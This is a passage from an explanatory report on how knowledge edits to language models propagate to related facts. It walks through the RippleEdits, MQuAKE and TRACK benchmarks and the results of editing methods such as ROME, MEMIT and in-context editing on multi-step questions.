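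The compositionality tests combine the edit with one other fact. In compositionality I, that fact is about the edit's new object, here Nicholas Carminowe. Once he is Prince's sibling, his profession is the profession of a sibling of Prince. In compositionality II, the other fact links a different subject to Prince. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so Carminowe is now a sibling of the label's founder, and a question about this need not mention Prince.

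Only these three tests measure propagation. Subject aliasing is close to a rewording of the edited fact. Preservation and relation specificity measure whether the edit leaves other facts about the same person alone, whereas CounterFact's specificity score covers facts about other subjects.

All the RippleEdits questions are within two steps of the edited fact, so testing longer chains requires a different benchmark. Correcting Marta Vell's conviction would require an edit that removes a fact without adding another, and RippleEdits has no edits of that kind.

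### How Wikidata and hand-written rules produce the questions

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They used only 54 relations, such as sibling, mother and capital. For each one, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it. Changing someone's mother, for example, may change their siblings, aunts and uncles. They then wrote a rule for each dependent relation to work out the new answer.

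A program applies these rules to Wikidata to produce the logical generalization questions. For relation specificity, it uses the subject's other triples, except those with dependent relations. For compositionality I, it uses the triples about the new object, and for compositionality II, the triples that have the edited subject as their object. The aliases also come from Wikidata. Hand-written templates such as "The date of birth of … is" then turn each triple into a sentence for the model to complete.

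It is hard to keep such rules consistent. Cohen and colleagues' rule for siblings is that a person has the same mother as their sibling. This would give Prince Nicholas Carminowe's mother, yet in their illustration of relation specificity his mother must stay the same. Both can hold only if Nicholas Carminowe acquires Prince's mother instead. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 random questions by hand and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical, but they were checking for mismatches such as "the capital of Hillary Clinton", not whether each answer followed from the edit.

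The edits fall into three subsets:

- Recent edits add triples that Wikidata editors had changed within a period of 250 days after July 2022.
- Random edits start from subjects at every level of prominence, measured by how many triples Wikidata has about them. The program swaps the true object for another of the same type.
- Popular edits do the same for subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. In one example, Bill Gates's spouse changes from Melinda Gates to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

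Cohen and colleagues report 5,000 edits in their abstract, but their table lists 2,000 Recent, 1,000 Random and 1,000 Popular edits, a total of 4,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) also counts 2,000 Random and Popular edits together. The discrepancy may come from the sampling. Cohen and colleagues describe drawing 200 facts from each of ten groups for the Random subset, which would give 2,000 Random facts and 5,000 edits overall, but they don't explain the difference.

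Later papers report even fewer edits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports 885 in the Popular subset, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 839.

### Which edits and questions count

Cohen and colleagues score a question only if the model knew the other facts needed to answer it before the edit. A model that never learned who Nicholas Carminowe was cannot name his profession, however good the edit is. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for example, they first check that the model can name her children before they ask about the new siblings. They also drop any edit that fails to make the model give the new answer to the edited question itself.

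The filter helps distinguish a model's ignorance from a failure to propagate an edit, but it removes many edits and questions. For LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, 784 of the 1,000 Popular edits remained, with 87% of their questions. In the Random subset, 796 edits remained, but with only 49% of their questions, and GPT-J kept only 34% of the questions. The scores for obscure subjects therefore describe the minority of facts that the model had learned about them. The remaining questions also differ between models, so small differences in their scores mean little.

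Scoring is lenient. The model generates up to 20 tokens, and the answer counts as correct if any accepted name for the right object appears among them. For preservation, naming one of the remaining objects is enough.

### What the weight edits changed

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to adjust the weight changes of ordinary fine-tuning so that they stay local. The table shows some of their results for the Popular subset, as percentages of correct answers. The in-context rows show the results of stating the new fact in the prompt.

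| Method and model | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 21.2 | 43.9 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 7.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 100 | 100 | 24.8 | 50.2 |
| ROME, LLaMA | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 49.4 |
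| ROME, GPT-NeoX | 36.4 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.8 | 59.7 |
| In-context, LLaMA | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| In-context, GPT-3 | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 | 77.7 |

Cohen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 38 to 66% for the weight edits. The averages in their tables are a little higher, ranging from 38.8% for MEND on GPT-2 XL with Random edits to 71.4% for ROME on GPT-NeoX with Recent edits.

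These averages overstate how well edits carry over, because two of the six scores, aliasing and preservation, raise them without measuring any consequence of the edit. Aliasing was at least 86.8% in every combination of method, model and subset, and preservation was near 100% for Popular subjects. ROME averages 49.4% on LLaMA, but about 25% on the three propagation tests.

Relation specificity was also low. After a ROME edit to a popular subject, LLaMA correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions about the subject's other relations that it had answered correctly before the edit.

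The methods also did poorly on different tests. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% vs. 26.5%) but lower on compositionality I (17.0% vs. 37.9%). ROME's overall average rose with model size, from GPT-2 with 345 million weights to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

ROME's formula suggests that the method should do better on questions that contain the edited name than on questions that reach the person indirectly. The results support this for Popular subjects but not for Random ones. For Popular subjects, ROME on GPT-J scored 44.1% on compositionality I, where the name appears, and 21.0% on compositionality II. For Random subjects, it scored 40.8% on compositionality I and 49.9% on compositionality II.

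### Famous and obscure subjects

The results differ most between the Random and Popular subsets. After a ROME edit, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical generalization questions correctly for Random subjects but only 5.5% for Popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that severity could explain this gap, since more facts about a famous person depend on the edited fact.

| Logical generalization (%) | Recent | Random | Popular |
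|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 15.2 | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| ROME, LLaMA | 16.7 | 54.3 | 22.0 |
| In-context, LLaMA | 59.6 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| In-context, GPT-3 | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| *Average daily views of the subject's Wikipedia page* | *190* | *68* | *7,377* |

Fame probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Subjects in the Recent subset are nearly as obscure as those in the Random subset, yet their scores are much closer to those of the Popular subset. The gap also appears with in-context editing, which doesn't change the weights, so part of it must come from the questions or from what the models had already learned. The three subsets contain different mixtures of relations, and some relations may have easier rules.

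Even so, the result suggests that a correction to one fact about a celebrity would probably hold under each of her names, but a model like GPT-J might keep nearly all the wrong answers that follow from the old claim by simple rules. The Popular edits insert false facts, so a true correction could do better.

For someone as little known as Marta Vell, 53.8% looks more encouraging, but it comes from only the one-third of questions that survived the filter. On GPT-J, ROME scored only 15.2% on preservation for Random subjects, compared with 99.0% for Popular ones. ROME cannot add an answer alongside existing ones, so editing a fact about an obscure person may replace true facts of the same kind. The preservation score is uncertain because there are only about four preservation questions for every ten edits.

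### Stating the new fact in the prompt

For the Prince edit, the in-context prompt opens with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". Because this method doesn't need access to the model's weights, Cohen and colleagues could also test it on GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion weights.

Averaged over the three subsets, the baseline beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The largest gains came on questions that combine the edit with another fact. For Popular subjects, LLaMA's score on compositionality I rose from 37.4% with ROME to 85.1% with the baseline, and on compositionality II from 16.2% to 67.6%. One likely reason is that the baseline puts the edited fact in the prompt, where the model can use it whatever name the question contains.

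The lead did not hold for Recent edits on GPT-NeoX, where ROME was slightly ahead, by 71.4% to 69.9%. Cohen and colleagues left GPT-2 XL and GPT-J out of this comparison because they could be tested on at most 20% of the edits in any subset. LLaMA did about as well as GPT-3 overall, so a larger model did not guarantee a better result.

The experiment also doesn't test how to find the right correction. Cohen and colleagues put it in front of each question, but a developer would need software to choose it from a store of corrections. If a user asks for a list of mayors with convictions, the software may not retrieve the correction about Vell. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that with one retrieval method on Qwen3-32B, a newer model, the retrieved facts and examples interfered with answers that should have stayed the same.

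### What the wrong answers looked like

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers each for ROME and the in-context baseline on three models, and sorted them into three groups. In some, the model repeated the old answer. In others, it gave a noncommittal reply such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The rest were new errors, either a wrong object or unrelated text.

The old answer accounted for only 10 to 32% of the failures. With ROME on LLaMA, 20.5% of the wrong answers were the old one, 45% were noncommittal and 34.5% were new errors. With the in-context baseline, 11% were the old answer, 71% were noncommittal and 18% were new errors. On GPT-2 XL, new errors were the most common failure under both methods, at just over 40%.

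The distinction matters to a person who complains about a false claim because, after a correction, a model that gets the length of Vell's prison sentence wrong may be more likely to answer "unknown" or give a new figure than to repeat the original eighteen months. A developer who searches the model's answers for the old claim would then find little, although "unknown" still suggests that there was a sentence. The finding is consistent with the evidence that old answers survive in the weights, since that evidence concerned the edited fact itself and these failures concern other questions.

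GPT-3 may have scored lower than LLaMA on logical generalization with the in-context baseline because it gave more noncommittal replies. On 100 of these questions, Cohen and colleagues found such replies in 49% of cases for GPT-3 and 28% for LLaMA. Some of GPT-3's failures may therefore reflect caution rather than an inability to work out the consequence.

### Facts that share weights change together

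Cohen and colleagues measured which consequences failed but not why. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a possible explanation, that an edit spreads to facts the model stores in similar places, whether or not those facts follow from the edit.

To compare two facts, they used gradients. The gradient for a fact is a list with one number per weight, which gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the probability of the answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity of two such lists:

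GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here qₓ and aₓ are the question and answer for the edited fact, q_y and a_y are those for the related fact, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights. The result is 1 if the same small change to the weights would raise both probabilities in the same proportions, and 0 if the two gradients are at right angles.

Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, mainly with Popular edits. For each consequence, they measured how often the right answer appeared in 50 sampled replies and how much the edit raised its probability. Facts with higher GradSim changed more reliably, with correlations of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation in the preservation and relation specificity tests, where the answer should stay the same.

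The correlation probably overstates how well GradSim predicts propagation. The points in Qin and colleagues' plots form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within either one. The researchers also say they have shown correlation, not causation, and they offer no method for improving propagation.

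Three kinds of failure make their idea more plausible. Their example is an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian:

- When asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models also answered "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar.
- When asked which language he speaks, the models often answered "Syria" again. Qin and colleagues expected "Arabic", although citizenship only makes that likelier, and the gradient for the wrong answer was closer to the edited fact.
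- An edit in one language mostly failed to change the answer in another. They tested this on Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, and found GradSim values near zero.

In their abstract, Qin and colleagues associate such failures with very low GradSim, but failures with negation come from high GradSim. This could matter for corrections, since many are negations. If "Marta Vell was convicted of bribery" and "Marta Vell was not convicted of bribery" depend on nearly the same weights, training a model to produce the denial might also strengthen the claim, though Qin and colleagues did not test this.

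Huang, Liu and colleagues found a related pattern for five editing methods on GPT-J. With most of them, edits carried over better between facts that training had already tied to the same weights. But edits also did more damage to facts that should have stayed the same when those facts' keys were closer to the edited key, as ROME's formula also predicts. This analysis, too, is only correlational.

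### Newer models and editors on the same tests

Most of these results come from models released by early 2023. Several later studies used the Popular subset with newer models or methods. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, followed the original protocol for 100 edits made with MEMIT. *SUIT* (2025) compares the SUIT method with AlphaEdit and MEMIT, also on 100 edits. Cao and colleagues used 120 edits.

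| Source | Method and model | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Jo | MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 19% | 45% | 100% | 65% |
| Park and Jo | MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 39% | 100% | 41% |
| *SUIT* | AlphaEdit | 21% | 48% | 100% | 60% |
| *SUIT* | SUIT | 26% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Cao and colleagues | ROME, Llama 2 7B | not tested | 20% | 73% | 53% |
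| Cao and colleagues | In-context (IKE), Llama 2 7B | not tested | 6% | 5% | 86% |

Scores for logical generalization have barely changed since ROME scored 22.0% on the first LLaMA, while scores for relation specificity are clearly higher than the 20.6% measured then. On compositionality II, all three methods compared in *SUIT* scored zero, and ROME scored 4% in tests by Cao and colleagues.

The studies are hard to compare. Park and Jo averaged only over successful edits, which made up 44% of edits on Llama 3 and 99% on Qwen2.5. MEMIT scored 100% on aliasing in their tests but 13% in the *SUIT* comparison.

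In-context editing keeps its lead in one new study but not in another. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared methods on the same 100 edits and checked that each edit had worked. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored 39.6% on GPT-J and 43.8% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 13.1% and 14.5% for ROME. The unedited Qwen2.5 scored 15.2%, so the ROME edits did not improve its score.

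In the tests by Cao and colleagues, by contrast, IKE, an in-context method that adds worked examples to the prompt, did worse than ROME on everything except relation specificity. The examples may have led the model to apply the new fact only to the exact name it had seen. The result at least shows that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal.

Huang, Liu and colleagues reported much higher scores. With Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached 60.5% on logical generalization, and their own method, JNO, reached 72.1%. However, they gave every editor a set of related facts along with each edit, including consequences derived with logical rules, so the model didn't have to make many of the inferences that RippleEdits was meant to test. In a separate analysis of five methods on GPT-J, they also found that after editing, the model went from right to wrong on an average of 64.7% of the facts that should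 have stayed the same.

The models in these newer studies have at most eight billion weights, fewer than the GPT-NeoX model that Cohen and colleagues used in 2023. Propagation improved with model size in that earlier work, but the newer studies don't test whether it keeps improving in the much larger models now in use. A later section covers results on a variant of the benchmark for PropMEND, a method that trains an editor specifically to propagate facts.

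## Replacing the British prime minister: questions that need two or more steps

MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, has longer chains of facts than RippleEdits, with up to four steps. Its best-known example concerns the British prime minister. Suppose a model's training text dates from Boris Johnson's time in office, and a developer edits the model to answer that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak. If asked who is married to the British prime minister, the model should now name Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty, instead of Carrie Johnson. The edit mentions neither woman, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it already has. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, and each fact in the chain is a hop.

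### How MQuAKE builds its chains

Like the RippleEdits questions, the chains come from Wikidata. According to Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, the benchmark's creators picked 37 common relations by hand, kept the most common fifth of the entities, and followed links from one entity to the next for two, three or four steps. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each chain into three differently worded questions. A model passes if it answers any one of the three correctly, which makes the score somewhat lenient.

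The benchmark has a real-change set of 1,868 cases based on facts that have changed, such as Sunak becoming prime minister, and a counterfactual set of about 9,200 cases with false edits. In one counterfactual case, the edits say that George Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America, so the author of *1984* died in North America. Most studies use a sample of 3,000 counterfactual cases, with 1,000 chains of each length and an average of two edited facts per chain.

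### From single facts to chains

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should answer 81% of two-step questions, 73% of three-step questions and 66% of four-step questions correctly. Only a larger drop in accuracy should be attributed to the editing method.

The numbers for this comparison come from He and colleagues at University College London, who used ROME on GPT-J and asked about each step separately as well as about the whole chain. One of their questions is "Which country is the tallest building in the world in?" They could edit the first fact, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and the answer becomes France, or the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain and the answer becomes Spain. The table shows the results for edits to layer 5, the layer with the best average. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

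| Edited fact | Edited fact alone | Other fact alone | Expected for the chain | Observed for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in the chain | 92.5% | 90.8% | 84.0% | 28.3% |
| Second in the chain | 79.7% | 74.9% | 59.7% | 3.9% |

Independent errors clearly don't explain this. The product is too high a standard, though, because models also fail at chains with no edited facts. The unedited models in Shi's experiments scored 51 to 55%, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 55.7% on MQuAKE questions that no edit affected (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *DeepEdit*). Even compared with a standard of about one half, ROME's accuracy was considerably lower when the edit came first in the chain and close to zero when it came second.

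Other editing methods did no better. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with the edits from 100 cases active, Wang and colleagues measured scores of 7.2% for MEND and 7.9% for MEMIT. The questions in that sample need three steps on average, so if errors were independent, the model would have to get each step right about 43% of the time to reach MEMIT's score.

IKE and ICE, which state the edits in the prompt, reached 12.5% and 12.9%, far below what Cohen and colleagues found for LLaMA when the prompt held just one new fact. With 100 cases, the prompt held around two hundred new facts, most of them irrelevant to the question.

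### Errors in the benchmark

Some of MQuAKE's answers are wrong when cases are edited together, because an edit from one case can change a fact that another treats as unedited. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another depends on his real citizenship. Wang and colleagues found that such conflicts made the answers to 998 of the 3,000 cases wrong when all were edited at once.

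Zhong and colleagues confirmed that figure and showed that it depends heavily on the number of edits. Conflicts between edited cases affect 14 of the first 100 cases and 265 of 1,000, but none if researchers edit one case at a time. Zhong and colleagues also report that editing just 100 cases makes the expected answers wrong for 67% of all cases in the 3,000-case sample and 76% in the real-change set. These errors affect questions that should have kept their old answers. They don't change the original evaluation's scores because it asked only about edited cases, but for the same reason it cannot detect an editor that makes a model answer the unedited questions wrongly.

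Another error occurs no matter how few cases are edited. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only what religion Mohler follows. Even if a model applied an edit about his employer perfectly, nothing in these questions would call for using it.

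Removing the errors changed the scores of different methods by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues dropped the 998 broken cases, which left 2,002:

| Method and model | 100 cases edited: original set | 100 cases edited: 2,002-case set | All cases edited: original set | All cases edited: 2,002-case set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 7.2% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 7.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
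| MeLLo, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 16.3% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepEdit, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 27.6% | 29.5% | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| DeepEdit, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 47.2% | 60.1% | 38.0% | 53.7% |

The mistakes lowered the scores of the better methods, but they did not cause the weight editors to fail. Zhong and colleagues, who repaired the cases instead of dropping them, found the same thing with 1,000 cases edited. Their method, GWalk, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, while MeLLo hardly changed (14.4% and 14.6%). But on the real-change set, MeLLo improved from 30.8% to 44.4%.

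Some methods also appear to have been tuned to the benchmark. PokeMQA trains some of its components on the counterfactual cases outside the 3,000-case sample. On a cleaned set with all cases edited, it answered 30.8% of the cases from its training portion correctly but only 3.3% of the others. MeLLo, which has no such training, scored 7.7% and 4.6% on the same two groups.

### Why the second lookup comes too late

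A transformer passes a question through its layers once for each token it produces, always in the same order. To answer the question about the prime minister's wife in a single pass, the model must first identify the British prime minister as Sunak and then look up Sunak's wife in later layers. This account comes from He and colleagues, who base it on 2024 work by Eden Biran and others. That work found that models identify the person in the middle of such a chain in early layers and finish the reasoning in later ones. If the model identifies Sunak only after the layers that hold the fact about his wife, it cannot go back to them, which is known as the "hopping too late" problem.

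An edit to the second fact fails for a related reason. Suppose a developer edits the name of Sunak's wife in an early layer. ROME stores the new value under a key computed from Sunak's name, but the question contains only "the British prime minister". At that depth the model has not yet linked the phrase to Sunak, so little in the layer's input matches the key. By the time it makes that link, the computation has passed the edited layer.

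This implies that an edit to the first fact should work best in early layers and an edit to the second in late ones. He and colleagues' scores for ROME on GPT-J, in the upper rows of this table, match that prediction. The specificity scores come from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits.

| Edited layers | Two-step accuracy, first fact edited | Two-step accuracy, second fact edited | Average | Specificity |
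|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

A developer cannot choose the right layer in advance, because the same fact may be the first step in answering one question and the second step in answering another. "Rishi Sunak is prime minister" is the first step when the question is about the prime minister's wife, and the second when it is about who governs the country where Big Ben stands.

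Corrections about a person may usually fall in the unfavourable position, the second step of the chain. To answer whether the mayor of Orrin has a criminal conviction, for example, the model must first identify the mayor as Marta Vell and then recall the correction about her. When the corrected fact came second, an edit to a single layer produced the right answer at most 10% of the time.

The other locate-and-edit methods may have the same weakness. *CaKE* (2025) classes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as methods that edit early layers. MEMIT edits several layers in GPT-J, but they are adjacent and near the start. IFMET, the method in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), edits early and late layers for this reason. Its main tests edit one MQuAKE case at a time, so conflicts between cases cannot affect the results.

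### Two further failures of ROME

ROME's edits also become more sensitive to wording in later layers. When He and colleagues asked for the edited fact on its own, but in different words, accuracy was 92.5% after an edit to layer 5 and 31.7% after an edit to layer 20. They traced this to the key that the model computes for a name, which depends more on the surrounding text in later layers. The average cosine similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, which makes an edit stored under one key harder to reach from the other.

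This alone could explain why late edits to the first fact do badly, but not why late edits to the second do better. Dividing the two-step score by the score for the edited fact alone roughly removes the effect of wording. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 31% to 10% for the first fact and rises from 5% to 36% for the second. These results still fit the timing explanation, though the evidence comes from a single model and covers only ROME and two-step questions.

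He and colleagues call the remaining failure overfitting. After an edit to the first fact, the model sometimes gives the edited answer when the question asks for the next one. Asked who is married to the prime minister, it might answer "Rishi Sunak". They measured how many more questions the model would have got right if it had been unable to give the intermediate answer. Such answers blocked 3.2% of otherwise correct answers in the unedited GPT-J, 29.8% after an edit to layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers. (The counts behind these percentages don't match the accuracy scores, so they are probably best read as a trend.)

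Like Holmov and colleagues, they suspect that the old fact remains in the model, masked by a stronger signal for the new one. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens after the edit. A signal strong enough to outweigh the old answer may also outweigh the rest of the question.

### Six copies of the same edit

No single layer suits every question, so He and colleagues wrote the same fact into several, a method they call redundant editing. They ran ROME separately on each chosen layer of the original model, then loaded all the edited layers together, so that each held a full copy of the fact. This makes it more likely that one copy lies at a usable depth, wherever the fact falls in a chain of steps.

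With six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. For edits to the first fact, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

The side effects were severe. Specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the model preferred the new answer to the true one for most neighbouring facts. The fluency score, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 620.9 to 289.8. Consistency, which measures whether longer passages fit the new fact, fell from 78.8 to 19.7. He and colleagues recommend editing fewer, earlier layers when ordinary text quality matters more than answering multi-step questions.

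The gain may also not reflect reasoning. When the edit changes the second fact, the edited answer is the right answer to the whole question. If the edit puts the Burj Khalifa in Spain, a model that answers "Spain" to almost any question about famous buildings will get the two-step question right without identifying the tallest one. The specificity score suggests that the six-layer edit made the model overuse the edited answer in a similar way. When the edit changes the first fact, repeating the edited answer is wrong, and the extra copies did not help on those questions. He and colleagues don't distinguish between reasoning and repetition. One test would be to ask where the second-tallest building is and see whether the model still answers "Spain".

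### When the model writes out its reasoning

All these scores come from tests where the model has to answer at once. He and colleagues put eight questions with short answers before each test question to discourage the model from writing out intermediate steps, because they wanted to study what happens inside the network.

The timing problem largely disappears if the model writes its steps down. Once it has written "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak", it processes Sunak's name from the first layer, so it can still use every layer that might hold a fact about his wife. The written name also provides a matching key for any edit stored under it. The model can still make a mistake at each step, but assuming that these mistakes are independent then gives a reasonable estimate of how often the whole chain should succeed.

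MeLLo, introduced with the MQuAKE benchmark, builds on this idea. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the edited facts in a separate store. The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers the first. The software then fetches the stored fact closest in meaning to that smaller question. If the fact conflicts with the model's answer, the model adopts the fact, then moves on to the next step.

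MeLLo's check for contradictions is a weak point. In one case, the edits make the basketball coach Tyronn Lue a flanker, link that position to cricket and move the origin of cricket to the Netherlands. Asked which country his sport comes from, the model first answered that he specialises in basketball. MeLLo then retrieved the edited fact that he plays as a flanker, but the model found no contradiction and gave the United States as its final answer instead of the Netherlands. The edited fact did contradict the model's first answer, but only through a further inference, which MeLLo relies on the model to make.

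DeepEdit, Wang and colleagues' own method, uses a stored fact over the model's version and checks that each step is new, follows from the previous one, agrees with the edits and bears on the question. On 429 chains in which all four facts had been edited, it scored 51.3% with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, compared with 3.7% for MeLLo. It had scored 47.2% on the standard sample, so four edits didn't make the task harder. That makes sense if the software can look up every step and the model doesn't have to remember any of them.

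These methods also depend on the model following a fairly elaborate prompt. When Zhong and colleagues ran DeepEdit on two other seven-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, it scored below 1%, probably because the models did not follow the examples' format.

### TRACK: when the model has the facts and still fails

When a model answers a multi-step question wrongly after an edit, the cause could be the editing method or the model itself. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACK, a benchmark that helps tell these causes apart by giving the model the missing facts. TRACK uses true facts instead of counterfactual ones. For example, one question asks where the British prime minister's spouse was born, which requires knowing that the prime minister is Keir Starmer, not Sunak, the outdated answer.

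TRACK contains 500 questions based on Wikidata, 500 programming tasks and 500 mathematics problems. The researchers split each question into the separate facts it requires, four on average for the Wikidata questions. They ask the model about each fact ten times and count it as known if the most frequent answer is correct. They then ask the model the full question, once on its own and once with the facts it lacked. An AI judge checks the final answer and whether the written reasoning contains every required fact.

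The results for the Wikidata questions vary enormously between models. The table gives the share of right final answers:

| Model | No new facts | New facts in the prompt | In the prompt, with longer reasoning | Fine-tuned on the new facts | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6% | 34.0% | not tested | 35.2% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.1% | 90.9% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
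| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% | 93.7% | 93.8% (o4-mini) | not tested | not tested |

The Qwen and GPT models did very well on the Wikidata questions when the prompt included the new facts. Feng and colleagues stress that supplying new facts yields limited gains and can even reduce performance, which is true of the Llama models and of the programming tasks. Size doesn't explain why the Llama models did worse than the Qwen models, because the smallest Qwen model has less than a sixth as many weights as the largest Llama model. The Llama results are odd enough to suggest a problem with how those models handled this particular prompt.

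A model can answer correctly without using the new facts. For example, it may reason from the former prime minister and still be right because the former and new prime ministers' spouses were born in the same country. When Feng and colleagues also required the reasoning to contain every fact, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 93.7% to 70.8% and Llama-3.2 11B's from 34.0% to 13.1%. However, a model that leaves an obvious step out of its written reasoning will fail this stricter test. On the mathematics problems, longer reasoning raised Qwen-3 1.7B's share of right answers from 57.6% to 75.6%, but the share of its solutions that contained every required fact fell from 66.8% to 19.3%.

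Some models scored lower when the prompt contained extra facts. When it included the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen-3 8B's stricter score fell from 77.7% to 51.5%, and from 73.6% to 11.2% when it reasoned at length. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. A developer who plans to put every correction about every person into the prompt would therefore need to know whether extra facts lower her model's score.

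In the programming tasks, o4-mini's reasoning contained all the required facts 77.0% of the time, but the model both had the facts in its reasoning and produced a working program in only 40.6% of tasks. No editing method could close this gap, because the model often failed even when it had the facts and used them.

A low score on multi-step questions therefore doesn't prove that the editing method failed. The fairer measure is the gap between the edited model's score and the score of the same model with the new facts in its prompt. For Qwen-3 8B on the Wikidata questions, this gap is 63 points for fine-tuning, so the model could do the reasoning but fine-tuning didn't supply what it needed. The score doesn't show whether the model failed to learn the facts or learned them in a form it couldn't combine. For Llama-3.2 11B there is no gap, so a better editing method would probably have changed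 little. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat on MQuAKE, MEMIT scored only 5 points below the better of the two prompting methods, but both prompting methods had to find one chain of facts among about two hundred. Repeating that test with only the relevant facts in the prompt would show how much of MEMIT's 92% failure rate is due to MEMIT.

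## Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

By supplying the missing facts, Feng and colleagues could distinguish failures of the editing method from failures of the model. Either judgment is sound only if the expected answers were right. Someone had to choose those answers by deciding which facts should change after each edit, and Cohen and colleagues, for instance, used hand-written rules. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that for many edits nobody can reliably specify the right answers, because the edit leaves too much undetermined. They then built a small artificial world in which they could calculate them.

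### One edit, many possible worlds

Philosophers have long studied how people should change their beliefs when they learn something that conflicts with them. The classic theory, AGM, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, treats a belief as something a person either has or lacks. It holds that a person who learns something new should restore consistency by giving up the beliefs that explain least, but there is still no agreed way to identify those beliefs. Bayesian theories use degrees of belief between 0 and 1, called credences, and Hase and colleagues take these theories as their standard.

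Their argument starts from the premise that a new fact is often consistent with several versions of the world. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. One proposal is to prefer the version most similar to the present world, but it is often unclear which one that is. Denials leave especially many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several possible addresses and little reason to prefer one. Likewise, if Marta Vell has no criminal conviction, she may have been acquitted or never charged.

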